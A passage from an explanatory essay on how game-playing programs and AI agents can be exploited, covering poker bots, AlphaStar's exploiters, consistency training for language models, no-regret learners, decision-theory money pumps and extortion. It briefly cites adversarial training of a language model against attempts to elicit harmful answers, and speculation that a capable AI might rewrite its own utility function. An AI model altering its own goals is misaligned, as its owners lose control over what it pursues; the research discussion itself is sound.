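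Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, measured how much such simplifications could cost. Nobody can calculate a program's full exploitability in a game this large, so they built a simpler opponent that knows the program's strategy and plays as follows:

1. It starts by treating every pair of cards the program could hold as equally likely.
2. Each time the program acts, it updates those probabilities according to how often the program would act that way with each pair.
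3. It considers several possible bets and chooses the one with the highest expected winnings, assuming that nobody bets again afterwards.

The expected winnings from a bet are

f × P + (1 − f) × [w × (P + a) − (1 − w) × (c + a)],

where P is the money already in the pot, c is what the opponent must add to match the program's last bet, and a is what it bets on top. The program folds with probability f, and if it doesn't, the opponent wins with probability w. Suppose the pot holds $100, there is nothing to match, and the opponent considers betting $100. If the program would fold 40% of the time and the opponent would win 45% of the remaining hands, the bet is worth $40 + 0.6 × ($90 − $55), or $61. The opponent's average winnings over many hands are a lower bound on exploitability, since a cleverer opponent could win more.

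In the 2016 computer poker championship, the top three programs finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of each other. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand.) Lisý and Bowling tested the second- and third-placed programs and two older ones. Each lost more than 3.18 big blinds per hand to the opponent the researchers used. A player who folded every hand would lose only 0.75, so the programs had a very large weakness that the tournament results did not reveal.

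Another program in the study distinguished every possible hand but planned for only four actions: folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and betting everything. It would lose 90 thousandths per hand to the best opponent limited to those actions. When Lisý and Bowling let their opponent use other bet sizes in the last two rounds, that opponent won 2,403 thousandths per hand. Testing the program only against the four actions would have missed most of this weakness.

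Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, used its opponents' bets to find gaps in its list of bet sizes. In January 2017, it played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals over 20 days. According to Brown and Sandholm (2017), each evening it identified the first-round bet sizes that the professionals had used most and that were furthest from the sizes on its list. Overnight it calculated how to respond to some of them, and by morning it had added the responses that were ready.

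Brown and Sandholm call these repairs "universal" because they work against all opponents. Libratus used the professionals' bets to decide where to look for a weakness, then calculated a strategy for the rest of the hand that was meant to lose as little as possible to any opponent. It didn't base that strategy on the professionals' habits, which they could have changed. For example, if they had often bluffed with a bet of $150 and Libratus had learned to call that bet more often, they could have stopped bluffing and bet $150 only with strong hands.

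Still, each overnight repair covered only one bet size. In the later rounds, Libratus could respond to any bet, even one nobody had made before, by working out a new response after the opponent made it. It aimed to make the opponent no better off choosing an unlisted bet than the best listed one. Brown and Sandholm proved that if Libratus's estimates of what the opponent could win are off by at most Δ, its exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest it could reach by changing only that part of its strategy. In smaller versions of poker, this method cut exploitability more than tenfold compared with treating an unlisted bet as a listed one.

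Libratus won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Since it used all its methods together, the result doesn't show how much the overnight repairs added. Beating four professionals also doesn't prove that nobody could exploit Libratus, because the 2016 championship had just shown that a program can do well against its opponents and still be exploitable.

### StarCraft: opponents trained to find flaws

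AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, faced many kinds of attack before anyone outside DeepMind could try one. StarCraft strategies often beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that a program which practises only against itself may therefore forget how to beat its earlier versions, and may cycle through the same strategies without getting better overall.

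To prevent this, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained a league of programs. They trained the main agents to beat every agent in the league, and other agents, called exploiters, to find flaws in either the current main agents or the league as a whole. They regularly reset the exploiters to an early version so that they would keep finding different strategies.

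The main agents spent half their games on past members of the league, with more games against those that still beat them. The chance of meeting an opponent was proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x was the agent's chance of winning and p set how strongly to favour hard opponents. The agent would therefore often meet an opponent that used a rare but effective exploit, and never meet one it always beat. In a simplified experiment, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the whole league's score for resisting exploitation from 6% to 62%.

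In a sample match described in Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI*, AlphaStar used a single unit to plug a gap in its defensive wall. Vinyals credited this to the training in general and especially to the exploiters, which attacked imperfect walls.

The benefits seem to have extended beyond the league. As training went on, the main agents did better against test opponents that followed particular human strategies and were not used in training. Exploiters also won less often, but they faced an agent that kept changing, whereas KataGo's attackers could study a frozen copy for as long as they needed.

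AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. But it played anonymously, so its opponents couldn't practise against it, and Vinyals and colleagues note that the matches don't directly measure how exploitable it would be under repeated play. The professional player Grzegorz Komincz told DeepMind he could still spot some weaknesses.

### Training a language model against a bettor

None of these programs learned to give consistent answers to differently worded questions. Andrews's *Revealed Rationality* proposes training language models to do so, using penalties for probabilities and choices that don't fit together. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using their Dutch-book calculation as a training reward for a whole set of answers. The calculation is exact, so it may give a less noisy signal than a second model trained to judge the answers. Neither paper includes an experiment with this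 training.

Daniel Dragonevskiy's *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* did so because of a theorem about the two groups of writers described earlier, who disagree about a claim and write in different styles. Suppose the groups are equally large, and each uses its own style with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and the other group's style with probability (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is greater than zero. A model that predicts their text perfectly will give the claim a probability of (1 + ρ)/2 in one style and (1 − ρ)/2 in the other, so a bettor can make a sure profit of ρ dollars on a pair of $1 tickets. In the earlier example, ρ was 0.2.

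More text or a larger model doesn't remove this gap, because the inconsistent answers are the correct predictions. Ordinary training scores each prediction in its own context and never compares answers across contexts. But the theorem covers only training to predict text. Chat models get further training, which could narrow or widen the gap.

Dragonevskiy's remedy is to add a penalty that does compare answers. In its fuller version, training minimises

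task loss + λ × (the trader's sure profit) + μ × (p − t)².

The task loss penalises wrong answers to factual questions, such as which of two rivers is longer. The trader is a program that bets against the model's probabilities. In the last term, p is the model's probability for a statement and t is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if false. The numbers λ and μ set the weight of each penalty.

The trader makes two kinds of bet, staking one unit in total on each. If the model assigns probability p to a statement and q to its negation, the trader makes a sure profit of |p + q − 1|/2. If the model assigns probability p₁ to a statement when asked a yes-or-no question in Russian and p₂ when asked a true-or-false question in English, the sure profit is |p₁ − p₂|/2.

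The accuracy term, (p − t)², matters because a model can stop the trader from profiting without becoming more accurate. Suppose the model assigns 90% probability to a true statement and 30% to its negation, so the trader makes 0.1. Lowering the negation to 10% removes the profit, but so does lowering the true statement to 70% or answering 50% to both.

The first training experiment used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and left out the accuracy term. Training against the trader cut the trader's median profit on negations to 0.003, compared with 0.331 for a control model trained only on the task. But two of the four runs became consistent without being informative. In such cases, the model either answered 50% to everything or gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but had little to do with the truth. In the two failed runs, the model did no better than chance on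 questions that required combining comparisons, such as working out that A is longer than C because A is longer than B and B is longer than C.

Andrews and Sarkar's proposed reward would need a similar safeguard, because a model in their stock test could avoid every Dutch book by giving each of the four ranges a 25% chance, whatever the stock had been doing.

### How far the training carried over

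Dragonevskiy then added the accuracy term and ran the full training and the control ten times each. A later experiment used the accuracy term without the trader, which shows how much the term and the trader each contributed.

| Test | Before training | Control | Accuracy term only | Accuracy term and trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit on negations | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Mean profit across question formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |
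| Mean profit on transitivity bets | 0.0036 | 0.020 | – | 0.0015 |
| Correct answers on new facts | 55% | 83% | – | 85% |

The accuracy term alone cut the profit on negations by a factor of 2.4, and adding the trader cut it by a further factor of about 80. The accuracy term alone didn't reduce the profit from betting across question formats. Adding the trader cut that profit by roughly two thirds, but a bettor could still make about 4 cents per dollar staked.

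The test questions didn't appear in the training, so the model had not simply memorised consistent answers. It also improved on a pattern that the trader never bet on, transitivity in beliefs about facts (as distinct from preferences). If A is longer than B and B is longer than C, then A must be longer than C, so the probability of the last statement must be at least the sum of the probabilities of the first two minus one. The model trained against the trader ended up slightly better at this, on average, than it had started, while the control got worse.

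Dragonevskiy predicted that training on bets involving two statements would not improve consistency on patterns involving three. The results for conjunctions, where the probability of two things both being true can't exceed the probability of either, were closer to this prediction. In the first experiment, the average profit on them was 0.070 before training and 0.069 after. In the control, it rose to 0.118, so training against the trader may have prevented some damage, but it didn't make the model more consistent than before. Transitivity may have improved because it involved the same comparisons that the trader had bet on, such as "longer than".

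Dragonevskiy repeated the training on another small model, Phi-3.5-mini, and then made the test stricter by changing the phrase for negation from "it is not the case that" to "it is false that" (both in Russian). On the new phrase, the profit was 0.0052, compared with 0.126 for the control, so most of the improvement carried over. But the profit had been below 0.00001 on the familiar phrase, so the model had learned partly how negation works and partly how to handle one phrase.

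In another experiment, the trader had to learn to tell four profitable bets from four decoys, seeing only the prices and superficial features such as whether two statements shared words. It learned to put 75% of its budget on the profitable bets, up from about half. The model trained against it was about as consistent as one trained against the exact calculation, but did worse on the questions that combine comparisons. An opponent that learns can replace a hand-written list of bets, with some loss of stability.

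Results were weaker for a model with 7 billion parameters. The profit on negations fell from 0.118 to zero, but the profit across question formats fell only from 0.059 to 0.030. One of the four runs collapsed and got only 51% of facts right. Four more runs with different penalty weights did not collapse, but that is too few to show that the problem is gone.

Low profit is also less reassuring for the larger model, which was almost certain of most of its answers even before this training. If it gives a statement 100% and its negation 0%, a bettor has no sure profit, whether or not the statement is true. Where the model lacked knowledge, its certainty could make it easier to exploit. On comparisons of river length, the median profit was 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5, so the model was often sure of both a statement and its negation, or of opposite answers to the same question in different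 words.

### Why some repairs carry over and others don't

Libratus calculated its repairs from the rules of poker, which limit what any opponent can do, so the repairs also applied to opponents it had never met. KataGo learned from examples of an attack, so the next attacker only needed to find an example that was different enough. An agent's owner can sometimes do what Libratus did. In the coffee bean game, for example, the $4 price floor works against any story a buyer tells, including new ones. But the owner can't calculate how long the seller should hold out for $6 in the same way, because a buyer can write anything and the seller doesn't know what the buyer would pay.

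Dragonevskiy's models also learned from examples, but those examples all followed one simple rule, that the probabilities of any statement and its negation must add up to one. KataGo's examples also had something in common that human players can easily state. The difference may be that the trader penalised any departure from the rule, on a wide range of statements, while KataGo's training rewarded it only for winning games, which it could do in practice by remembering the particular kinds of ring that appeared in them.

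More varied attackers probably help. In the nine rounds of attack and repair on KataGo, every adversary built on the previous one, and all of them attacked rings. AlphaStar's exploiters repeatedly started over and looked for weaknesses in different opponents. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a larger and more diverse set of attacks, but finding attacks already took 18 times as much computing power as the repairs. Some evidence from language models suggests that resistance can spread to attacks not used in training. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), a model trained against an adapting attacker also became much better at resisting other methods of eliciting harmful answers, especially those that use readable text.

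An agent can also protect itself by doing more computation when it makes a decision. Libratus computed a response to each unfamiliar bet, and GPT-OSS-120B gave almost perfectly consistent forecasts when it was given all 14 questions together. Neither needed earlier exposure to the exploit. Searching further ahead reduced KataGo's losses but didn't eliminate them, because the search still used the network's poor evaluations of rings to choose which continuations to explore.

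Dragonevskiy's results look better than KataGo's partly because the test was easier. If Tseng and colleagues had only replayed the original attack, their defences would have looked almost perfect. Dragonevskiy's tests used new questions, but mostly of the kinds the model had trained on. For those questions, the reported figures are the largest profit any bettor could guarantee from the two kinds of bet. A real opponent could also invent new wordings, switch to a third language or add a remark about a gut feeling. To test the repair the way KataGo's defences were tested, a researcher would have to freeze the trained model and reward a new trader for finding any set of questions, in any wording, that guaranteed a profit.

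## If exploitation pushes agents toward consistency, what would they converge on?

The most ambitious forecast is about AI systems that can rewrite themselves. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* that self-improvement would make such systems converge on one architecture, an expected-utility maximiser, which he derived from John von Neumann's work on microeconomics. A system that noticed it was paying for swaps that returned it to where it started would have a reason to change the preferences behind them, because it could use the money for its goals.

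Most current agents can't rewrite themselves, and a system that could might decline to. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) argues that an AI would have reason to fear a more capable successor, much as people do. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) gives a more specific reason. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and is considering a successor that breaks the cycle by preferring A to C. The successor would pay to swap C for A, which the original system would consider a change for the worse because it prefers C.

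In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) makes a weaker claim that doesn't require self-improvement. She thinks inconsistency creates an incentive for change, though its strength is unknown. The agent might correct itself, its makers might correct it, or more consistent agents might outcompete it. In her example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than she could have had for $5, which gives her and the assistant's makers a reason to change it.

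Grace expects such changes to make an agent less conflicted but otherwise leave it much the same. An agent that has valued a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue balls will probably settle on about twelve. Agents that started with different values would therefore still have different values after becoming consistent. She points out that people remain inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years, though machines may change much faster. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) also concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence but no guarantee of it.

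Grace was replying to Rohin Shah, who had argued that any behaviour can be described as maximising expected utility. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) gives the example of a robot that only twitches. Let U(h, a) be 1 if the robot would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The robot maximises U by twitching. Grace answers that an agent can be inconsistent with the preferences it actually has, even if an observer could invent others that fit its behaviour. The gym assistant can be judged against its user's preferences, since she wanted to keep her money.

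Shah also notes that an intelligent agent might leave some failures alone because fixing them isn't worth the effort. Bales argues that an agent gains nothing from immunity to an exploit that nobody attempts, and that an opponent who can't use its inconsistencies may turn to fraud or threats. Developers could instead spend the effort teaching the agent about financial markets. Perfect consistency may also take too much computation when an agent has to distinguish many situations. Company boards face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Bales therefore expects at most a push towards consistency, mainly in situations that agents often meet and especially where exploitation is a serious risk.

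### Where would the pressure be strongest?

A rough estimate of the pressure on an agent's owner is

N × r × L × d,

where N is the number of deals a year, r is the share in which an opponent exploits an inconsistency, L is the average loss in those deals, and d is the share of the losses that the owner notices and traces to the inconsistency. The owner has a financial reason to repair the agent if this figure is higher than the yearly cost of the repair.

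Suppose a company uses one agent for three tasks. The figures below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Task | Deals a year | Share exploited | Loss per exploit | Total loss | Share noticed | Noticed loss | Cost of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posting prices on an exchange | 1,000,000 | 1% | $2 | $20,000 | 90% | $18,000 | $5,000 |
| Ordering office supplies | 20,000 | 2% | $10 | $4,000 | 10% | $400 | $2,000 |
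| Negotiating supply contracts | 200 | 5% | $5,000 | $50,000 | 5% | $2,500 | $20,000 |

The company would repair only the posted prices, although it loses more than twice as much on contracts. An exchange records every trade, so the company can easily find a pattern of losses there, but it can rarely tell from a negotiation log whether inconsistency raised the price. If it started rerunning its negotiations in neutral wording and caught half of the losses, the loss it noticed would rise to $25,000 and the contract repair would pay for itself. Better testing can therefore increase the pressure toward consistency even if opponents don't change their behaviour.

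The result also depends on how long a repair lasts. If opponents found a way around the price repair after three months, it would save only $4,500, less than its $5,000 cost. Opponents who could no longer profit from the posted prices might turn to the contracts, which would raise the share exploited there.

### Patches, one rule, or outside software

If the company kept making whichever repairs paid for themselves, it could end up with a collection of patches. The agent's posted prices would be consistent with one another, but its contract terms would still depend on how suppliers worded their offers. A researcher would then find that known exploits failed but new ones still worked in tasks the company hadn't repaired. The list of special instructions would also keep growing.

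Training might instead give the model one rule for weighing money, time and risk. To test for this, a researcher could use the agent's insurance purchases to estimate how much it would pay to avoid a given risk, then use that estimate to predict its choice between a reliable supplier and a cheaper, less reliable one. If such predictions held across many tasks, including ones where the agent had never lost money, that would be good evidence that it was using one rule. Buchanan and Foster's results for their fine-tuned model cover only investments, so they don't provide that evidence.

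Outside software could also make the agent consistent. A program might store every price the agent has quoted and adjust each new one to fit the earlier ones. The whole system would then pass a test that the model failed on its own. The difference would matter to anyone who used the same model without the program, though not to an opponent who can only deal with the whole system.

Such a program would remove most of the pressure to retrain the model, and the better it worked, the less pressure would remain. Suppose it cut the noticed loss on posted prices from $18,000 to $1,000 a year. Retraining the model could then save at most another $1,000 a year on that task, so the company would have little reason to pay for it.

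### Learning rules that opponents can exploit

An agent that follows one rule in every deal can still lose to an opponent who knows the rule. Many programs that bid in auctions learn from past results using a no-regret algorithm. After T rounds, the program's regret is

max over i of Σₜ rᵢ,ₜ − Σₜ r₍chosen₎,ₜ,

where rᵢ,ₜ is what option i would have earned in round t and r₍chosen₎,ₜ is what the program's choice actually earned. In other words, regret is how much more the program would have made by picking the best single option and sticking to it. With a no-regret algorithm, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero over time.

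Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, showed how a seller can exploit many of these algorithms. Suppose a buyer can ask for an item in each of 1,200 rounds but learns the price only after asking. The item's value to the buyer varies randomly between rounds. It is worth 25 cents in half of them, 50 cents in a quarter and $1 in a quarter. The buyer tallies its gains and losses separately for each value, and asks as long as asking at that value has made it money overall. The seller gives the item away for the first 600 rounds, then charges $1.

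- When the item is worth $1, the buyer asks throughout, because it never loses.
- When the item is worth 50 cents, the buyer gains 50 cents each time in the first half and loses 50 cents each time in the second. It keeps asking until its gains run out at the end.
- When the item is worth 25 cents, the buyer gains 25 cents each time and then loses 75, so its gains run out around round 800 and it stops.

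The seller makes $200 between rounds 601 and 800, when the buyer always asks, and another $200 in the last 400 rounds, when the buyer asks half the time. The total is $400, whereas the best fixed price would bring in $300. By offering more options, the seller could take almost all of the item's value to the buyer, which is $600 on average. Yet the buyer has practically no regret. When the item was worth 50 cents, for instance, the buyer ended up with nothing, the same as if it had never asked.

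This buyer relies on old prices for too long. Past prices are real evidence about the next one, so the buyer isn't inconsistent in the way that a seller swayed by a story is. Braverman and colleagues point out that the buyer has no obvious way of knowing whether the high prices are permanent or an anomaly.

They also give a learning rule that solves the problem. The buyer compares its results at each value with what it would have earned by acting as it did at lower values. In the example, it would notice that it had stopped asking at 25 cents and would have done better by stopping at 50 cents too. If it had stopped at both values after round 800, the seller would have made only $300. Against a buyer using this rule, a seller can do no better in the long run than charge the best fixed price.

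Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, studied the same question in games where the learner's payoffs don't vary at random. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a player could get per round by announcing a strategy to an opponent who then responds as well as possible. Under mild assumptions, a player can get about that much against any no-regret learner. In some games where the learner has three or more options, the player can get more if the learner is "mean-based", meaning roughly that it nearly always picks whatever has earned the most so far. This extra profit can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, as *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) notes.

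A learner can prevent this by meeting a stricter standard, called no swap regret. In hindsight, it must have little to gain from switching to another option in every round where it chose a particular one. For example, a purchasing agent would ask whether it should have bought from supplier Y every time it bought from supplier X, as well as whether it should have bought from Y all along. Deng and colleagues proved that nobody can get more than the Stackelberg value against such a learner in the long run. Even against a weaker learner, finding the best way to exploit it can be computationally hard, as *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) shows.

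The opponent doesn't need to know the exact algorithm, though. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) describes an auction for many buyers that takes almost all the value they could get from the item, as long as every buyer is mean-based. Copies of one model can certainly share a weakness, but so can buyers running different software.

If competition pushed many agents towards the same rule, any weakness left in that rule would become more profitable to find. Suppose it costs $10,000 to find an exploit that earns $5 from each agent. The exploit would earn $5,000 if 1,000 agents followed the rule, which wouldn't cover the cost of finding it, but $50,000 if 10,000 did.

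### Which decision theory would competition favour?

Even agents that maximise expected utility can disagree about how to calculate it. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, in which a very accurate predictor offers an agent two boxes. One visibly contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

Causal decision theory evaluates a choice only by what it would cause. The choice can't change what is already in the boxes, so an agent following this theory takes both and gains an extra $1,000 whatever the second box contains. Evidential decision theory also considers what a choice is evidence for. Taking only the second box is strong evidence that it contains $1 million, so an agent following this theory takes only that box.

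*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an offer that costs a causal agent money it already had, which Newcomb's problem does not. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not choose. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer knows all this.

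Whichever box the buyer chooses has only a 25% chance of containing the $3, so it is worth 75 cents on average, and the buyer loses an average of 25 cents. An evidential agent sees this and declines.

A causal agent reasons from what it believes before choosing. Let p₁ and p₂ be the agent's probabilities that the seller predicted box 1 and box 2, and p₀ its probability that she predicted neither. Box 1 then contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box has a probability of at least 50% of containing money. The agent estimates that this box is worth at least $1.50, so it buys the box, expecting to gain at least 50 cents.

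The seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance. With 55% accuracy, she could put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. A causal agent would expect to gain at least 5 cents but would lose 5.5 cents on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also turned the offer into a sure loss. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the agent pays her 20 cents. On Monday, the agent can see that it will buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so it pays the 20 cents, although it could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

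### Can causal decision theory be repaired?

One defence is that nobody could predict the agent well enough. If the buyer chose a box by tossing a coin that the seller couldn't predict, it would find the $3 half the time and gain 50 cents on average. But causal decision theory never requires the toss. It allows one only when the two boxes seem equally good, and then it also allows the buyer to simply pick either box. The seller could also empty both boxes if she saw a coin toss. Software may be especially easy to predict. As Oesterheld and Conitzer note, if a program doesn't use randomness, someone with its source code can predict it perfectly. An opponent with access to the same language model could make the offer to a copy first and see which box it chose.

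A defender could say instead that the theory was never meant for such cases. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that their offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show the theory's advantages, and that predictable agents such as computer programs need a theory that covers such cases. Another defence is that an agent may reasonably see things differently on Monday and Tuesday. In Newcomb's problem, the agent has a reason to change its mind once the predictor has acted, because it can no longer influence the boxes, but nothing like that happens between Monday and Tuesday.

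One modified version of the theory has the agent follow on Tuesday the plan it would have chosen on Monday. This agent would avoid paying the 20 cents, but it would still lose to the simpler offer, which involves only one decision. Another version requires a choice to look best even after the agent knows it will make that choice. This doesn't help either, because no option passes. For example, an agent that expected to decline would think both boxes were probably full and want to buy one.

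A more promising change is to let the agent consider several sets of probabilities and judge each option by whichever set is worst for that option. Box 1 is probably empty under one set, and box 2 is probably empty under another, so the agent declines both boxes here. It still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### Blackmail that works on evidential agents

Evidential decision theory has similar problems. Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. Before looking, an evidential agent would pay to commit itself to taking only the second box, but once it sees their contents, it takes both.

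Oesterheld and Conitzer also cite XOR Blackmail, a case from the philosopher Ben Levinstein and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares in which an evidential agent loses money to an opponent. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1 million. An honest and very accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He then writes to her asking for $1,000, but only if exactly one of these statements is true:

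- There are no termites, and he predicts that she will pay.
- There are termites, and he predicts that she won't pay.

When the letter arrives, paying is strong evidence that there are no termites, so an evidential agent pays. But the payment can't remove termites. If someone would pay, the predictor sends them the letter only when their house has no termites, so they lose $1,000 for nothing. A causal agent refuses because it ignores the evidence its payment would provide.

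An opponent could therefore sell boxes to causal agents and send letters to evidential ones. Levinstein and Soares defend a third theory, under which an agent declines the boxes and ignores the letters. The agent considers what would follow if its decision procedure gave a particular answer, including the effect on anyone who had predicted that answer. If predictors often made such offers, competition might favour such agents. But an owner could instead patch an agent to block these offers, for example with a rule against buying from anyone who sets the terms by predicting the agent's choice.

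The estimate of pressure suggests that competition currently does little to favor one of these theories over another. Nobody appears to have reported a commercial AI agent losing money to either scheme, so the share of deals exploited this way is probably close to zero. That share could rise if opponents began using copies of an agent to predict what it will do.

### Threats against agents that give in

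Predictability also matters when an opponent makes threats. Suppose an extortionist demands $100 from an AI agent that runs an online shop, and threatens to flood the shop with fake orders if it refuses. The flood would cost the shop $500 and the extortionist $20. An agent that considers only the current threat will pay, because $100 is less than $500. Its preferences can be perfectly consistent, but anyone who knows it decides this way can demand another $100 tomorrow.

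If the agent gives in with probability q, and the extortionist always carries out a threat that fails, his average profit is

100q − 20(1 − q).

This is positive only if q is greater than one sixth. He has no financial reason to threaten an agent known to give in less often than that. But a low average won't protect an agent whose response depends on wording. An agent that gives in to 5% of threats overall, but always to a particular story, will face extortionists who use that story. A consistent policy of refusing would protect it, and so would software that blocked the payment.

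A policy of refusing can still lose the shop money, because some extortionists won't know about it or won't believe it, and each threat they carry out costs the shop $500. The agent must also distinguish threats from ordinary bargaining. A seller who says "$70 or I'll sell to someone else" may have another buyer, and an agent that refused on principle would lose a good deal.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest that a highly capable AI might change its own utility function to resist blackmail, or to make its promises and threats more credible. The change would affect how other agents treated the AI only if they could see at least part of its utility function. The three also suggest that in a highly competitive environment, such systems might end up with nearly the same utility function, one suited to influencing other agents. Grace, by contrast, expects agents to stay close to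 the values they started with.

If Miller and colleagues are right, competition could change an agent's preferences as well as make the agent consistent. That could be a problem for an owner who only wanted the agent to run a shop. Competition also might not end the losses. If the shop's agent never paid and the extortionist's agent always carried out its threats, the shop would lose $500 and the extortionist $20 every time they met.
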